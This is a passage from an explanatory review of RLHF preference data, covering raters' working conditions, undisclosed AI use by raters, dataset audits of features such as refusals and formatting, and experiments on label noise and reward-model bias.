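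Of the respondents, 15% called their training highly effective, 49% moderately effective and 36% not effective. According to the report's summary, 87% regularly receive tasks for which they lack adequate training. That figure appears to include everyone who did not answer "never", including the 37% who answered "sometimes", meaning at least once a month. For 46%, the problem arose several times a week or more. The report also says that Google encouraged raters until late 2024 to skip specialised answers they lacked the expertise to judge, and then began encouraging them to rate the parts they understood. A rater who does this with a medical answer may score little besides its clarity.

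Only 14% of the workers surveyed found their employer's metrics for staying in good standing completely clear, while 50% found them somewhat unclear and 36% very unclear. The question was about how employers grade workers, but confusion about this can also affect how workers grade answers. A rater who doesn't know what counts as good work may try to guess what the reviewer would have chosen. One business specialist recalled that a reviewer without business expertise had marked down their work, and that managers often recommended completing more tasks instead of appealing.

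TechEquity and AWU-CWA both have a stake in the findings. The introduction to their questionnaire, *AI Raters/Data Workers Survey*, lists informing policy and building worker power among its aims. Workers with grievances were probably more likely to respond, so the percentages describe the 160 respondents, not the whole US workforce. The report also contains errors, such as describing 31% as "nearly a quarter". The accounts of unpaid overruns are harder to attribute to discontent, because they concern a specific rule. Bianet heard the same from a communications specialist on a project for a leading AI lab, where the client sharply cut the time per task while the number of workers tripled.

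The survey also leaves out raters in other countries. *Invisible Workers, Visible Harms* (2026), from the German development agency GIZ, covers data workers in South Asia, Southeast Asia and Sub-Saharan Africa. It relies on existing research and consultations, so its findings are not directly comparable with the survey's.

### Rating real ChatGPT conversations

*Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026) describes one current task in more detail, in which hundreds of contractors read real ChatGPT conversations. Cox obtained the project's instruction guides, chat messages and rating system. A contractor picks a task on a dashboard and reads a user's prompt, or sometimes a whole conversation, without seeing the username. A summary of the user's earlier requests sometimes appears above the text and may include where the person lives.

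Punto Informatico's *Le conversazioni con ChatGPT non sono segrete*, which relays the investigation, describes the remaining steps. The contractor writes one sentence on what the user is trying to achieve, then compares four answers from ChatGPT, noting at least three points where they match or don't match the behaviour OpenAI wants. The contractor scores each answer from 1 (unacceptable) to 7 (hard to improve) and explains their choice in writing.

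This format records more than a plain choice between two answers. If two raters disagree, their one-sentence summaries may reveal that they understood the request differently. Scores of 7, 6, 6 and 2 show that one answer is far worse than the rest, which a ranking would not show. OpenAI has not made public how much of this information it uses in training.

Under the guides, answers should be helpful, accurate and "appropriately warm". Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses* adds that contractors check for flattery, patronising language, overused emojis and claims of human experience. "I found some information" is acceptable, but "as a chef, I like to..." is not. Contractors flag obvious mistakes but do not otherwise grade factual accuracy. Other teams may do so, but in this project a well-written answer with a subtle error could score highly.

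One contractor in North America reported earning more than $50 an hour, over three times the median in the CWA and TechEquity survey. The recruitment agency Crossing Hurdles directs workers to Mercor, which pays them. Higher pay evidently does not guarantee clear instructions, since a reviewer called the work "very rote" and said the guidelines kept changing and often contradicted themselves. If the guidelines change halfway through a project, equally careful raters can give the same answer different scores. These complaints come from very few people, but the documents support their description of the task, and OpenAI confirmed that it filters conversations for personal information before contractors see them.

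### Labels that come from another model

For the follow-up article, Cox spoke to three contractors on various OpenAI projects, not necessarily Project Lily. All three said the rules forbid reviewers to use AI, and two said people had been let go for doing so. One admitted using AI and shared what they said was a termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of their work. Mercor told Cox that its contracts prohibit the practice and that it removes anyone it catches.

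People who check other contractors' work are not allowed to use AI-detection software, which OpenAI's internal guidance calls unreliable. They look for repetitive wording, typical punctuation and unusually fast work, which probably catches only careless users. HuffPost Greece's *«Αιμομιξία» στην Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, relaying interviews by New Scientist, quotes a worker who avoids detection by telling the chatbot to leave out its usual patterns. Andrew Lauzon, a union member who rated answers for Google through GlobalLogic, said managers themselves told raters to ask Gemini, Google's own model, when they didn't know something.

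#### How common it is

Cox's interviews don't give a rate, but researchers have measured it in other online work. For *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), Xu and Malkin ran a five-minute survey about drones in July and August 2025 and recorded participants' typing, copying and pasting. They flagged people who copied a question and pasted at least ten words from elsewhere, pasted something for every open question, or admitted using AI.

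Xu and Malkin flagged 4 of 50 people (8%) for suspected AI use on Prolific, a platform popular with academic researchers, and 41 of 49 (84%) on MTurk. With so few participants, the true rate on Prolific could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 19%. The MTurk figure may partly reflect coordinated accounts, because 41% of participants there had closely related internet addresses. Xu and Malkin had no independent way to confirm who had used AI. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West had estimated in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023) that 33 to 46% of MTurk workers used AI for a summarising task.

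Neither study measured contractors who rate answers for an AI developer. Those contractors face stricter checks, but a rater who asks a chatbot which answer is better and then clicks a button leaves no pasted text to detect. Speed is also a doubtful clue, because the people Xu and Malkin suspected of using AI took longer than the others, with a median of about 10 minutes compared with 6, though this difference was not statistically significant.

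#### What the trained model learns

If a contractor submits a chatbot's text as a demonstration, the policy learns to imitate that chatbot, including its mistakes. If a contractor lets a chatbot choose between two answers, the reward model learns to predict the chatbot's preferences. Suppose people are evenly split between a long answer and an equally good short one, while a popular chatbot picks the long one 90% of the time. If 20% of the labels secretly come from the chatbot, 58% of all labels will favour the long answer. If the base policy gives the two answers equally often, optimisation at strength 5 makes the policy choose the long one 83% of the time.

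Raters who consult the same chatbot tend to make the same mistakes, so they agree with one another and look reliable. Xu and Malkin found that suspected AI answers to an open question had a median length of 31 words, against 12 for the others, and were more similar in meaning. If the chatbot is a version of the model in training, the model is trained on its own existing tendencies as if they were human preferences.

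Developers also use AI feedback openly, and a capable model may judge a technical answer better than a hurried contractor. When they do, they choose the model, write its principles and can test it for bias. With undisclosed AI labels, developers don't know which labels came from a model or which model produced them, and may even use those labels as the human standard for checking AI feedback.

Cox also raises the risk of model collapse, in which models trained on AI-generated text get worse. In the New Scientist article, as quoted by HuffPost Greece, Mark Lee of the University of Birmingham calls this a worst case that is probably not happening, because even 10% human data can offset it. A reward model that has learned a chatbot's bias toward long answers is a different problem, and human labels reduce that bias but don't remove it.

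A fourth contractor, who had worked for several AI companies, told Cox they chose answers at random or deliberately picked the worst one. They doubted this made much difference among hundreds of raters, and for random error they are largely right. If 10% of labels came from people choosing at random, every lead over an even split would shrink by a tenth. If those people always picked the worse answer, the lead would shrink by a fifth, and the developer would need about 1.6 times as many labels to compensate. Unlike these errors, the chatbot's choices in the example create a preference that people don't have.

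### Stress and fatigue

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that stressful or distressing work gradually shifts what raters prefer. They call a sustained change in a rater's mood, attention or self-control a "rater state shift". They call it a "confound" when the rater's recorded choice reflects that state instead of a stable judgement of the answers.

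In their version of the Bradley-Terry formula, each state $s$ has its own rewards, and the data show the average preference across states:

$$\bar{p}(A \text{ beats } B) = \mathbb{E}_{s}\big[\sigma(r_{A,s} - r_{B,s})\big]$$

Independent shifts around a stable preference act like random error, while a persistent shift in one direction acts like systematic bias. Suppose rested raters are evenly split between an answer that comforts the user at once and one that moves quickly to advice, while strained raters choose the comforting answer 70% of the time. If half the labels come from strained raters, 60% of all labels will favour the comforting answer, the same lean that optimisation amplified in the sycophancy example.

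Shared conditions also make labels less informative. If every pair among 100 labels has a correlation of 0.1, the labels estimate the average only about as well as nine independent labels would. Checking whether raters agree would not reveal the problem, because raters under the same strain might agree more.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that workers might carry strain from reviewing harmful material into later preference tasks, or that the preference tasks might themselves be distressing. There is some evidence of strain. In the CWA and TechEquity survey, 62% said their employer offered no mental health support, and several interviewees described lasting distress from violent content. But Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk acknowledge that most public evidence concerns content moderation and safety labelling, and that there is much less on people who compare chatbot answers.

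Their paper proposes an audit and does not demonstrate an effect. It sets out five testable predictions and a pilot study that would look for unusually fast and intense emotional validation in public models' answers. Finding that style would not establish its cause, since developers may train for warmth deliberately and rested raters may like it too. A more direct test would have the same raters judge the same pairs of answers when rested and when strained, but public preference data rarely include a rater's workload or what they had seen earlier that day.

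None of these surveys, interviews or leaked documents links a working condition to a change in a trained model. Contractors don't see how developers use their scores, and developers don't publish models trained with and without a given condition. A developer could test whether a five-minute limit makes a model favour longer answers, for example, by having two similar groups of raters judge the same pairs of answers, one with the limit and one without, and then training a model on each group's labels.

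## What audits find in preference data and reward models

Developers seldom publish how their raters worked, but several have released the choices their raters made. Researchers can audit these datasets for patterns that a model could learn, such as a tendency for longer answers to win, before training anything and without knowing who the raters were. Interpreting these patterns is harder, because a considered preference, a guess and a misreading of the task are all recorded in the same way, as a win for one answer and a loss for the other.

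### How to read a dataset before training on it

The simplest audit starts with a feature that researchers already suspect, such as sycophancy in Sharma and colleagues (2023), and checks whether answers with that feature are preferred more often. But this approach misses features that nobody suspected. *What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that identifies features from the data instead.

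The method first converts both answers in a pair into embeddings, which are long lists of numbers that represent texts. Texts with similar meanings have similar embeddings. Subtracting one answer's embedding from the other's gives a numerical description of how the two differ, but people cannot read it directly. A small neural network called a sparse autoencoder then learns to rebuild these differences from a set of 32 features, using about four per pair. Because it uses so few at a time, each feature has to capture a difference that recurs across many pairs, such as one answer using emojis when the other doesn't.

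These features have no names, so Movva and colleagues gave GPT-5 five pairs in which a feature was strong and had it describe how the two answers in each pair differed. A smaller model then applied that description to 300 other pairs. If its results did not correlate with the network's values for the feature, the researchers dropped the feature.

Finally, a regression estimates how each feature relates to the raters' choices:

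$$P(A \text{ preferred}) = \sigma(\alpha + \beta_j z_j + \gamma \ell)$$

Here $z_j$ measures how much more strongly A shows feature $j$ than B does, $\ell$ is the difference in word count, and $\alpha$ is a constant. If $\beta_j$ is 0.4, one extra standard deviation of the feature multiplies A's odds of winning by about 1.5, raising a 50% chance of winning to about 60%. Answers with headings and bullet points tend to be long, so without the length term, the formatting coefficients would also reflect the effect of length.

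Movva and colleagues tested how well the features predict raters' choices by comparing them with an ordinary reward model trained on the same data. On a measure where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1, the features averaged 0.67 and the reward model 0.77, so a few readable features gave about two-thirds of the reward model's advantage over guessing. In one dataset, some raters had also explained their choices in writing. A language model judged that 60% of those explanations matched at least one feature active in the pair, compared with 33% for features picked at random from the inactive ones.

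Movva and colleagues removed questions with objective answers, such as those in mathematics and coding, because embeddings capture little about whether an answer is correct. Their audit therefore can't show how often raters miss factual errors, the problem a five-minute limit would probably worsen most.

### What the datasets can measure and what raters chose

Raters can only express preferences about differences between the answers they see. If both answers to every political question are neutral, the data can't show whether raters would have preferred a partisan one. Movva and colleagues call the features that vary within pairs "measurable preferences" and those that predict which answer raters choose "expressed preferences". Finding the measurable ones requires no labels, so a developer can check for gaps before paying raters.

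Two datasets show how the way developers generate answers affects the range of values raters can choose from. Raters for PRISM and Community Alignment got the same instruction, to start a conversation about values with a chatbot. PRISM's answers came from 21 models and differed mostly in style, tone and whether they engaged with the question at all. Community Alignment's answers came from a single model prompted to write four answers reflecting diverse values. They were fairly uniform in style but differed in content, for example in whether they raised social justice or environmental concerns. Prompting one model for diverse values evidently produced a wider range of values than using many models did.

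According to Movva and colleagues, Community Alignment argues that answers in existing datasets may vary too little to measure important differences in values around the world. Recruiting raters from more countries would not solve this. A rater with traditional religious views who sees four secular answers can only pick the one they dislike least, and the recorded choice will look like support for it.

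The audit covered seven datasets and concentrated on five. LMArena is a public website where visitors vote on which of two chatbots gave the better answer. HH-RLHF is the Anthropic dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness judgements that Siththaranjan and colleagues used. The Reddit data come from users' votes on comments. The table shows how many percentage points an answer's win rate changes when the answer has the feature, with length held constant.

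| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in win rate | How often the feature occurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 | 16% |
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold text | +19 | 45% |
| HH-RLHF | Engages with a violent or illegal request | −14 | 9% |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 | 23% |
| PRISM | Has a neutral, formal tone | +9 | 10% |
| PRISM | Declines to give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 | 20% |
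| Community Alignment | Gives practical steps instead of advice on mindset | +17 | 15% |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 | 13% |
| Reddit | Offers anecdotes or encouragement instead of guidance | +10 | 18% |

The datasets conflict most sharply over refusals. LMArena visitors vote heavily against them. Movva and colleagues read the pairs with the strongest refusal feature and found models correctly declining toxic requests, while the winning answer often contained unsafe material. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, answers that go along with violent or illegal requests lose. LMArena visitors type their own requests and want them fulfilled, while some of Anthropic's raters were told to judge harmlessness, so the difference may come from the task as much as from the people. The audit can't separate the two.

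Other features also have opposite effects in different datasets. Flippant jokes raise an answer's predicted win rate on Reddit and LMArena but lower it in HH-RLHF. Reddit users favour answers that take a critical stance and stress negative consequences, which is nearly the opposite of sycophancy, while Community Alignment's raters disfavour such answers. Developers often pool several of these datasets, so the source of each label becomes another form of hidden context.

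Raters within one dataset also differ. Community Alignment's raters were most divided over bulleted lists versus paragraphs. Overall they strongly prefer lists, but a model with a separate coefficient for each rater estimates that 18% of them prefer paragraphs.

#### Features that only accompany a preference

Movva and colleagues caution that their features correlate with raters' choices but may not cause them. In the sustainability result, for example, Community Alignment's raters were apparently penalising irrelevance, since in the examples sustainability had little to do with what the user had asked. A dislike of environmentalism seems less likely, because 75% of the raters describe themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning.

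A reward model can learn the pattern without learning its cause, though. It could learn to penalise any mention of sustainability, even in answers to questions about it. The penalty for uncertainty in HH-RLHF carries a similar risk. The raters may simply have wanted an answer where one was available, but a model could learn never to admit doubt. InstructGPT's raters, by contrast, may have taught the model to hedge habitually.

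#### Reversing 1,000 votes

To test whether the refusal feature affects training, Movva and colleagues trained a reward model with 3 billion parameters on LMArena votes and evaluated it on RewardBench 2, a test of how well reward models pick the best answer. It was right on 8.9% of the safety questions, compared with 25% for random choice, so it had learned to prefer unsafe answers. They then reversed the votes on the 1,000 pairs where the refusal feature was strongest and trained again. Safety accuracy rose to 46.2%, and other abilities, such as mathematics and following instructions, did not clearly change.

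This is stronger evidence than the regression, because the researchers changed the labels and saw the reward model change. The reward model still got most safety questions wrong, though, and the researchers did not train a chatbot with it. Changing the labels also overrides what visitors chose. Few people would object to this when the request is for help with a crime, but LMArena visitors also vote against answers that avoid sexual content. Whether to "correct" those votes is a policy decision that can't be settled from the data.

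LMArena's votes also produce a widely used ranking of chatbots, so the same bias affects how developers compare their products. Reversing the flagged votes changed the ratings of 16 of 30 models by at least 50 points.

### Whether a label records a preference

All of this analysis assumes that each label reflects a real preference. Ghafouri and colleagues question that assumption, drawing on sixty years of survey research. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that people who answered the same political question months apart often gave nearly unrelated answers, as if they had no stable opinion to report. Researchers call these answers non-attitudes. The PRISM rater's three scores for the same greeting are probably an example.

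Ghafouri and colleagues measured how common such reversals are by looking for cases where the same rater scored very similar material twice. They counted a gap of 15 points or more out of 100 as inconsistent. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (20%) were inconsistent, as were 240 of 673 (36%) in PluriHarms. For the median rater, the share was 56% in PRISM and 37% in PluriHarms.

The PRISM figure of 20% is unreliable. A robustness check in the same paper used the same similarity threshold but many more pairs, and it gave 55%. Also, only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs had both the same prompt and the same answer. In most of the others, the prompt was the same but the answer differed at least slightly, and raters are supposed to score different answers differently.

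The strictest comparison, which also required the answers to come from the same model, left 44 cases with an average gap of 35 points. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted these into four groups:

| Type | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude: no real preference | 25 | An accurate explanation of geocaching rules scored 89 and 15 |
| Constructed preference: a view formed on the spot | 14 | A neutral reply on whether Kanye West is a good role model scored 87 and 54 |
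| Measurement artifact: confusion or inattention | 4 | A reply that only repeated the user's words scored 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled view | 1 | A reply agreeing with a political statement scored 63 and 85 |

The distinction between the first two types is useful. A neutral answer about a celebrity can reasonably seem balanced one day and evasive the next, so even inconsistent scores carry some information about what the rater values, whereas scores for a greeting do not. But the percentages deserve little weight. The researchers assigned the types by their own judgement, and they classed all 18 greetings and similar pleasantries as non-attitudes because they could think of no preference that might apply. They also looked only at inconsistent scores, so the sample can't show how common each type is in PRISM as a whole.

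The prompts rated for harm in PluriHarms include three pairs that the researchers considered the same request in different words. Raters scored the two versions within 15 points of each other 71% of the time and more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. One rater gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls and 0 to a reworded version.

The averages for these pairs help to separate random error from systematic differences. For two versions of a question about reverse-engineering an app, 22% of raters gave scores more than 30 points apart, but the averages were 48 and 49, so the differences largely cancelled out. For the reactor prompts, the averages were 80 and 65, and adding raters would not close that gap. The wording alone could explain it, or the prompts may not be equivalent, since the first is about how to increase reactivity rapidly while ignoring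 alarms and the second is about how to maximise power while suppressing automatic shutdown. A single researcher decided which pairs counted as equivalent.

#### The harm verdicts that flip

The filter that reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of PluriHarms prompts uses each rater's scores for different prompts on one theme, such as privacy, rather than repeated ratings of the same prompt. It divides the variance of those scores by the variance expected if that rater's prompts had been grouped at random. Because the expected variance reflects the rater's own spread of scores, dividing by it removes some of the advantage that strict raters get from scoring everything near 100.

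A bigger problem is that this measure counts a rater who finds some privacy requests harmless and others dangerous as inconsistent, but counts a rater who condemns them all as consistent. This could explain why "consistent" raters gave harsher scores, and the filter may discard people who judge case by case. The paper also doesn't show how the 18.6% follows from the counts in its simulation. The simulation draws five raters per prompt, and the verdict changed on 17 prompts when only the more consistent half of raters was used and on 11 when only the less consistent half was used.

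Ghafouri and colleagues respond to other explanations for their results. They report that inconsistency persists among raters who pass attention checks and varies with content and wording, which suggests that better screening for inattention would not solve the problem. Demographic and psychological traits predicted almost none of the inconsistency, so a developer could not screen for it with a questionnaire either. A more elaborate statistical model of rater error might account for it. They accept that such models exist but argue that different kinds of inconsistency need different remedies, since a developer should discard a non-attitude but rewrite a question that raters misunderstand, and this argument holds even if their classification is rough.

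Others might object that errors average out over many labels. The paper's answer to this objection is weaker, because it relies on the link between inconsistency and leniency. The paper also leaves open whether removing or down-weighting inconsistent ratings produces a better reward model, which is the question that matters most to a developer.

Showing raters 5% of items twice would add only an estimated $250 to a $5,000 labelling budget. This would expose raters who answer erratically, but not those who misread the instructions in the same way every time.

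### Agreement rates and estimates of "noise"

Few preference datasets contain repeated items, so researchers usually judge reliability by how often different raters agree. InstructGPT's raters agreed 73% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from coin flips. Agreement depends heavily on which answers are being compared, since careful raters will almost always agree when one answer is plainly wrong but only about half the time when the two are equally good.

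*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) estimates that 39% of labels are wrong in HH-RLHF, 48% in the Reddit data, 4% in Nvidia's HelpSteer and 1% in PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset with both human and AI labels. The estimates come from Cleanlab, an open-source tool that flags labels that conflict with a trained classifier's predictions. No one re-examined the answers to check whether the flagged labels were wrong, and a label can be surprising given the rest of the data for reasons other than error.

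One reason is that a comparison gives little information about the quality of either answer alone. The HH-RLHF estimate covers 321,600 samples, exactly twice the number of pairs in the dataset, which suggests that Pan and colleagues treated each answer as a separate item marked good or bad. If a rater picks the better of two poor answers, the winner is labelled "good", and a classifier that correctly classifies it as poor will disagree with the label even though the rater made no mistake.

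Many pairs are also close to ties. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2024) audited HH-RLHF by having GPT-4 Turbo mark each answer as helpful or not and harmless or not. In 73% of pairs, it could not separate the two answers on these criteria. If a classifier couldn't separate them either, its predictions would contradict about half of those pairs' labels, or some 36% of all labels in the dataset. That is close to the whole estimate, even if every rater had chosen carefully on finer grounds.

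The SEAL audit gives another reason to doubt that 39% of the labels are random mistakes. If they were, even a perfect reward model could match only about 61% of labels it had not seen before, but the audit's reward model matched 74%. This evidence is only suggestive, because the model had trained on this dataset and may have memorised some labels.

Pan and colleagues assume that every answer has one true rating and count any other rating as an error, so their definition of noise cannot distinguish a group of raters with different values from a group that makes mistakes. This also affects their training method, which leaves out a share of the data equal to the estimated noise, choosing labels that conflict with those on similar answers. Applied to HH-RLHF, it would discard nearly two labels in five, probably including those that reflect a consistent minority view.

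Disagreement about safety partly follows cultural lines. Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026), in *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, searched 1,062 records and found only eight safety datasets that recorded both raters' demographics and where they came from. They used a long-running international survey to group countries into zones with similar values. In six of the datasets, a rater's zone helped predict safety ratings even after controlling for age, gender and, where available, ethnicity. They estimate that, without adequate cultural representation, about 10% of items would pass as safe even though raters from some part of the world would consider them unsafe.

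Cultural zone alone explained only about 5% of the variation between raters, and demographics explained about the same. Most differences between individuals remain unexplained and may come from personal values, carelessness or different readings of the task. Raters also use numerical scales differently. Some use only the ends and others cluster around a few points, so two raters can perceive the same harm and record different numbers. Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues (2025) address this problem in *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters*.

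### What reward models learn from the labels

A pattern in the data affects the policy only if the reward model learns it, so auditors also examine reward models directly. Revel and colleagues compared two small public reward models from the OpenAssistant project. Both had trained on the same three datasets, and the second had also trained on HH-RLHF. They had GPT-4 Turbo label every answer for 19 features, then used a regression to estimate how many points of reward each feature was worth.

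Before training on HH-RLHF, the reward model scored harmless answers 0.85 points lower than harmful ones with otherwise similar features. Afterwards it scored them 2.09 points higher, on a scale that ran from about −8.5 to 6.2. The reward for eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81. The dataset had therefore taught the reward model much of what Anthropic intended, but had not removed its earlier bias toward polished writing.

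After extra training, the reward model agreed with the human choice on 74% of HH-RLHF pairs, up from 57%. It still scored the rejected answer higher on the other 26%, including some pairs (8% of the total) on which it had agreed with the raters before the training. Revel and colleagues call the 26% "alignment resistance", but that term fits only if the human label is always the right target, and InstructGPT's raters disagreed with one another about as often.

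Revel and colleagues investigated the mismatches by comparing the human labels with GPT-4 Turbo's judgements, excluding pairs it considered tied. GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the human label on 86% of pairs that the reward model had scored in line with raters both before and after training, but on only 34% of those it had scored against them both times. Many of the persistent mismatches may therefore be labelling mistakes that the reward model was right not to learn. But the two models could also share a bias, because both learned from large bodies of text before preference training. Revel and colleagues could not test this because they did not have access to that text.

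Surface changes could affect the scores. When another model rewrote the style of a random 1% of the pairs while keeping the meaning, agreement with the human choices fell from 74% to 71%. Tone was the only feature with a statistically significant effect. When the preferred answer became less positive, the odds of a new mismatch rose by about 13%. This is a small effect in an old model with 435 million parameters, but optimisation can enlarge this kind of weakness.

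#### Biases that no rater supplied

*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) finds that the language model a developer turns into a reward model is itself a source of bias. The researchers searched all the individual tokens (words or fragments of words) that a reward model can score, and trained their own reward models under controlled conditions.

If a reward model's values come partly from pretraining, an audit of preference data can't account for all of them. Two developers could buy identical labels, start from different language models and end up with reward models that have different biases. Better-paid raters with clearer instructions would not remove the difference, and a developer who saw an unwanted bias in the finished chatbot might wrongly blame the raters. Training several reward models on the same labels, each from a different language model, would show how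 much of the bias came from the language model.

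## Experiments that corrupt the labels

Nobody knows which labels in a real preference dataset are wrong, so an audit can't measure how much damage the wrong ones do. Researchers instead add errors by reversing a chosen share of the labels, then compare a model trained on the result with one trained on the original data. If the errors are random, the model should in theory still rank the answers in the same order, but with smaller differences in reward.

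### Reward models trained on flipped labels

Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, flipped labels in four public datasets, including HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, and trained reward models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters. With 30% of labels flipped, accuracy on held-out pairs was between 79% and 95% of its peak, and the worst case was a 7-billion-parameter model trained on HH-RLHF. These results don't quite support the paper's conclusion that performance is unaffected until 30 to 40% of labels are flipped.

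Reporting accuracy as a percentage of its peak also understates the loss, because random guessing gets half the pairs right. Suppose the peak accuracy was 70%, which is 20 points better than guessing. A reward model that keeps 95% of that accuracy scores 66.5% and retains about four-fifths of the 20-point advantage. One that keeps 79% scores about 55% and retains only about a quarter.

Accuracy also ignores the size of the reward gap, since a pair counts as correct if the preferred answer scores higher by any amount. As Shen and colleagues flipped more labels, the predicted probability that the preferred answer would win moved towards 0.5. The formula predicts this compression, which means the policy gains much less reward by choosing the better answer, even where the order is still right. The reward model misorders close pairs first, because their gap soon becomes smaller than the model's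 usual estimation error.

Predictions moved towards 0.5 faster for HH-RLHF than for some of the other datasets. Shen and colleagues suggest that its labels may have contained more errors to begin with. But they also found that its paired answers were unusually similar, and even careful raters would split more evenly on such pairs.

*Aligning to Illusions* (2026), a later experiment on the same dataset, separates the two measures more clearly. Swapping 16% of the labels halved the average reward gap for one reward model, and swapping 33% halved it for a larger one, while accuracy fell less. With 50% swapped, the labels were random, but the correlation between scores and answer length rose to 0.39, from 0.16 with the original labels. Random labels can't teach a preference for length, so this tendency must come from the pretrained network or the training process. A reward model trained on very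 noisy labels may therefore have a systematic bias that no rater had.

Other tests of random error also show a gradual decline. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) replaced labels at random instead of reversing them. Scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, fell from 0.84 to 0.80 with 25% of labels replaced and to 0.76 with 50% replaced. About half of random replacements still favor the right response, so replacing 50% of labels is roughly equivalent to flipping 25%.

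### From the reward to the policy

Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, measured the trained policy instead. They needed correct labels to corrupt, so they trained an 11-billion-parameter reward model on human labels and treated its scores as correct. A 770-million-parameter policy wrote eight answers to each prompt, and the researchers paired these, labelled the pairs with the reward model and corrupted some of the labels. After DPO training, they counted how often the new policy's answers outscored the base policy's.

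When fewer than 30% of the labels were wrong, each additional 10 percentage points of wrong labels lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. The trained policy still beat the base policy more than half the time at 45%, but did worse than the base policy at 50%.

The factor $1-2e$ explains much of this acceleration. Raising the flip rate from 10% to 20% removes a quarter of the remaining signal, while raising it from 40% to 50% removes all of it. Gao and colleagues cite noise rates of 20 to 40% for preference data in current use. A developer with data in that range could be losing little or be close to the steep part of the curve, and couldn't tell which from agreement rates alone.

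The experiment included three kinds of noise. In one, every label had the same chance of flipping. In another, flips were more likely when two answers had similar scores. The third added random errors to the scores, as an imprecise reward model might. When the overall noise rate was the same, all three did similar harm, and Gao and colleagues infer that the rate matters more than the type. However, none of the three favoured a particular kind of answer, such as longer or more agreeable ones, so the result can't be extended from random error to systematic bias.

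Strengthening the penalty for moving away from the base policy did not help and sometimes hurt, presumably because it also weakens the response to correct labels. Discarding pairs with uncertain labels helped with some kinds of noise.

### Errors that cluster

Real raters probably make more mistakes on some pairs than on others, for instance when both answers are long or hard to read. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, give each pair its own flip probability $\varepsilon_i$. If $p_i$ is the policy's predicted probability of the recorded choice, the loss is

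$$L_i = -\log\big[(1-\varepsilon_i)\,p_i + \varepsilon_i\,(1-p_i)\big]$$

A pair with $\varepsilon_i = 0.5$ has no effect on training. If $\varepsilon_i$ is above 0.5, training favours the answer labelled as worse. A small logistic model estimates $\varepsilon_i$ from features of the pair, and training alternates between updating this model and updating the policy.

To test the method, they built a second logistic model that assigned flip probabilities based on the answers' length, their reward and how improbable the text was under the policy. They then reversed every label with a flip probability above 0.8. The table shows how often a 1-billion-parameter policy ranked clean test pairs correctly after training on UltraFeedback, a dataset with AI labels. The middle column gives results for the corrected loss of Chowdhury and colleagues, which assumes the same error rate for all pairs.

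| Labels flipped | Ordinary DPO | One error rate | Separate error rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 68% | 70% | 73% |
| 20% | 59% | 62% | 70% |
| 40% | 52% | 48% | 71% |

The same number of label errors does more harm when the errors are clustered. If 40% of labels are flipped evenly across the data, most labels are still correct for every type of pair. But if the flips are concentrated in certain types, those types may have no correct labels left, and collecting more of the same data would only reinforce the wrong ranking. Correcting for the average error rate doesn't help, because the correction is too strong for the clean pairs and too weak for the reversed ones.

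Accuracy could also stay high when the policy's writing got much worse. On HH_Golden, a dataset whose preferred and rejected answers differ sharply, flipping 10% of labels lowered ordinary DPO's accuracy from 99% to 94%, while its win rate against the starting model fell from 87% to 34%. The win rates are erratic, though. On UltraFeedback, ordinary DPO won 56% of comparisons with 20% of labels flipped and 65% with 30% flipped.

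The new method also had an advantage it would lack with real raters, because it assumed the same logistic form as the process that created the errors. Xu, Ye and colleagues limited it to length features to make the match less exact. The reversed pairs were also not necessarily ones that people find difficult, since the error process started from random weights and was trained only to produce the desired number of flips. With no added errors, the method's win rate on UltraFeedback was about the same as ordinary DPO's. In real data, the method would also have to distinguish errors from differences in taste. If labels on long pairs seem reversed, raters may have been tired, or they may have wanted something different from long answers.

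### Giving some raters more weight

*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) uses real disagreement between raters instead of added errors. Its method estimates how often each rater would choose A, B or a tie under each of those three possible true preferences. It infers the most likely true preference for each pair of responses, uses those preferences to update the rater estimates, and repeats the two steps until the estimates settle. It then drops the pairs inferred to be ties and gives more weight to pairs on which reliable raters agree. With five equally reliable raters, a unanimous pair counts about 1.7 times as much as a pair that splits 3 to 2.

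The experiments used two datasets and two models, an 8-billion-parameter Llama and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen from Alibaba. The first dataset, MultiPref, has 10,461 comparisons from 227 raters. With DPO, the method raised Llama's win rate on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, from 43.7% to 46.6%, and lowered Qwen's from 78.2% to 77.1%. Gains were larger with SimPO, a variant of DPO that leaves the base policy out of its loss, but most improvements were modest.

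Much of the benefit seems to come from leaving out contested pairs. In MultiPref, the share of comparisons treated as ties rose from 12% to 29%. When Huang and colleagues kept the agreement weights but removed the reliability estimates, Llama's Arena-Hard score fell to 42.5%, below ordinary DPO. Dropping the pairs on which raters reported the least confidence produced a score of 45.2% and achieved about half of the full method's gain.

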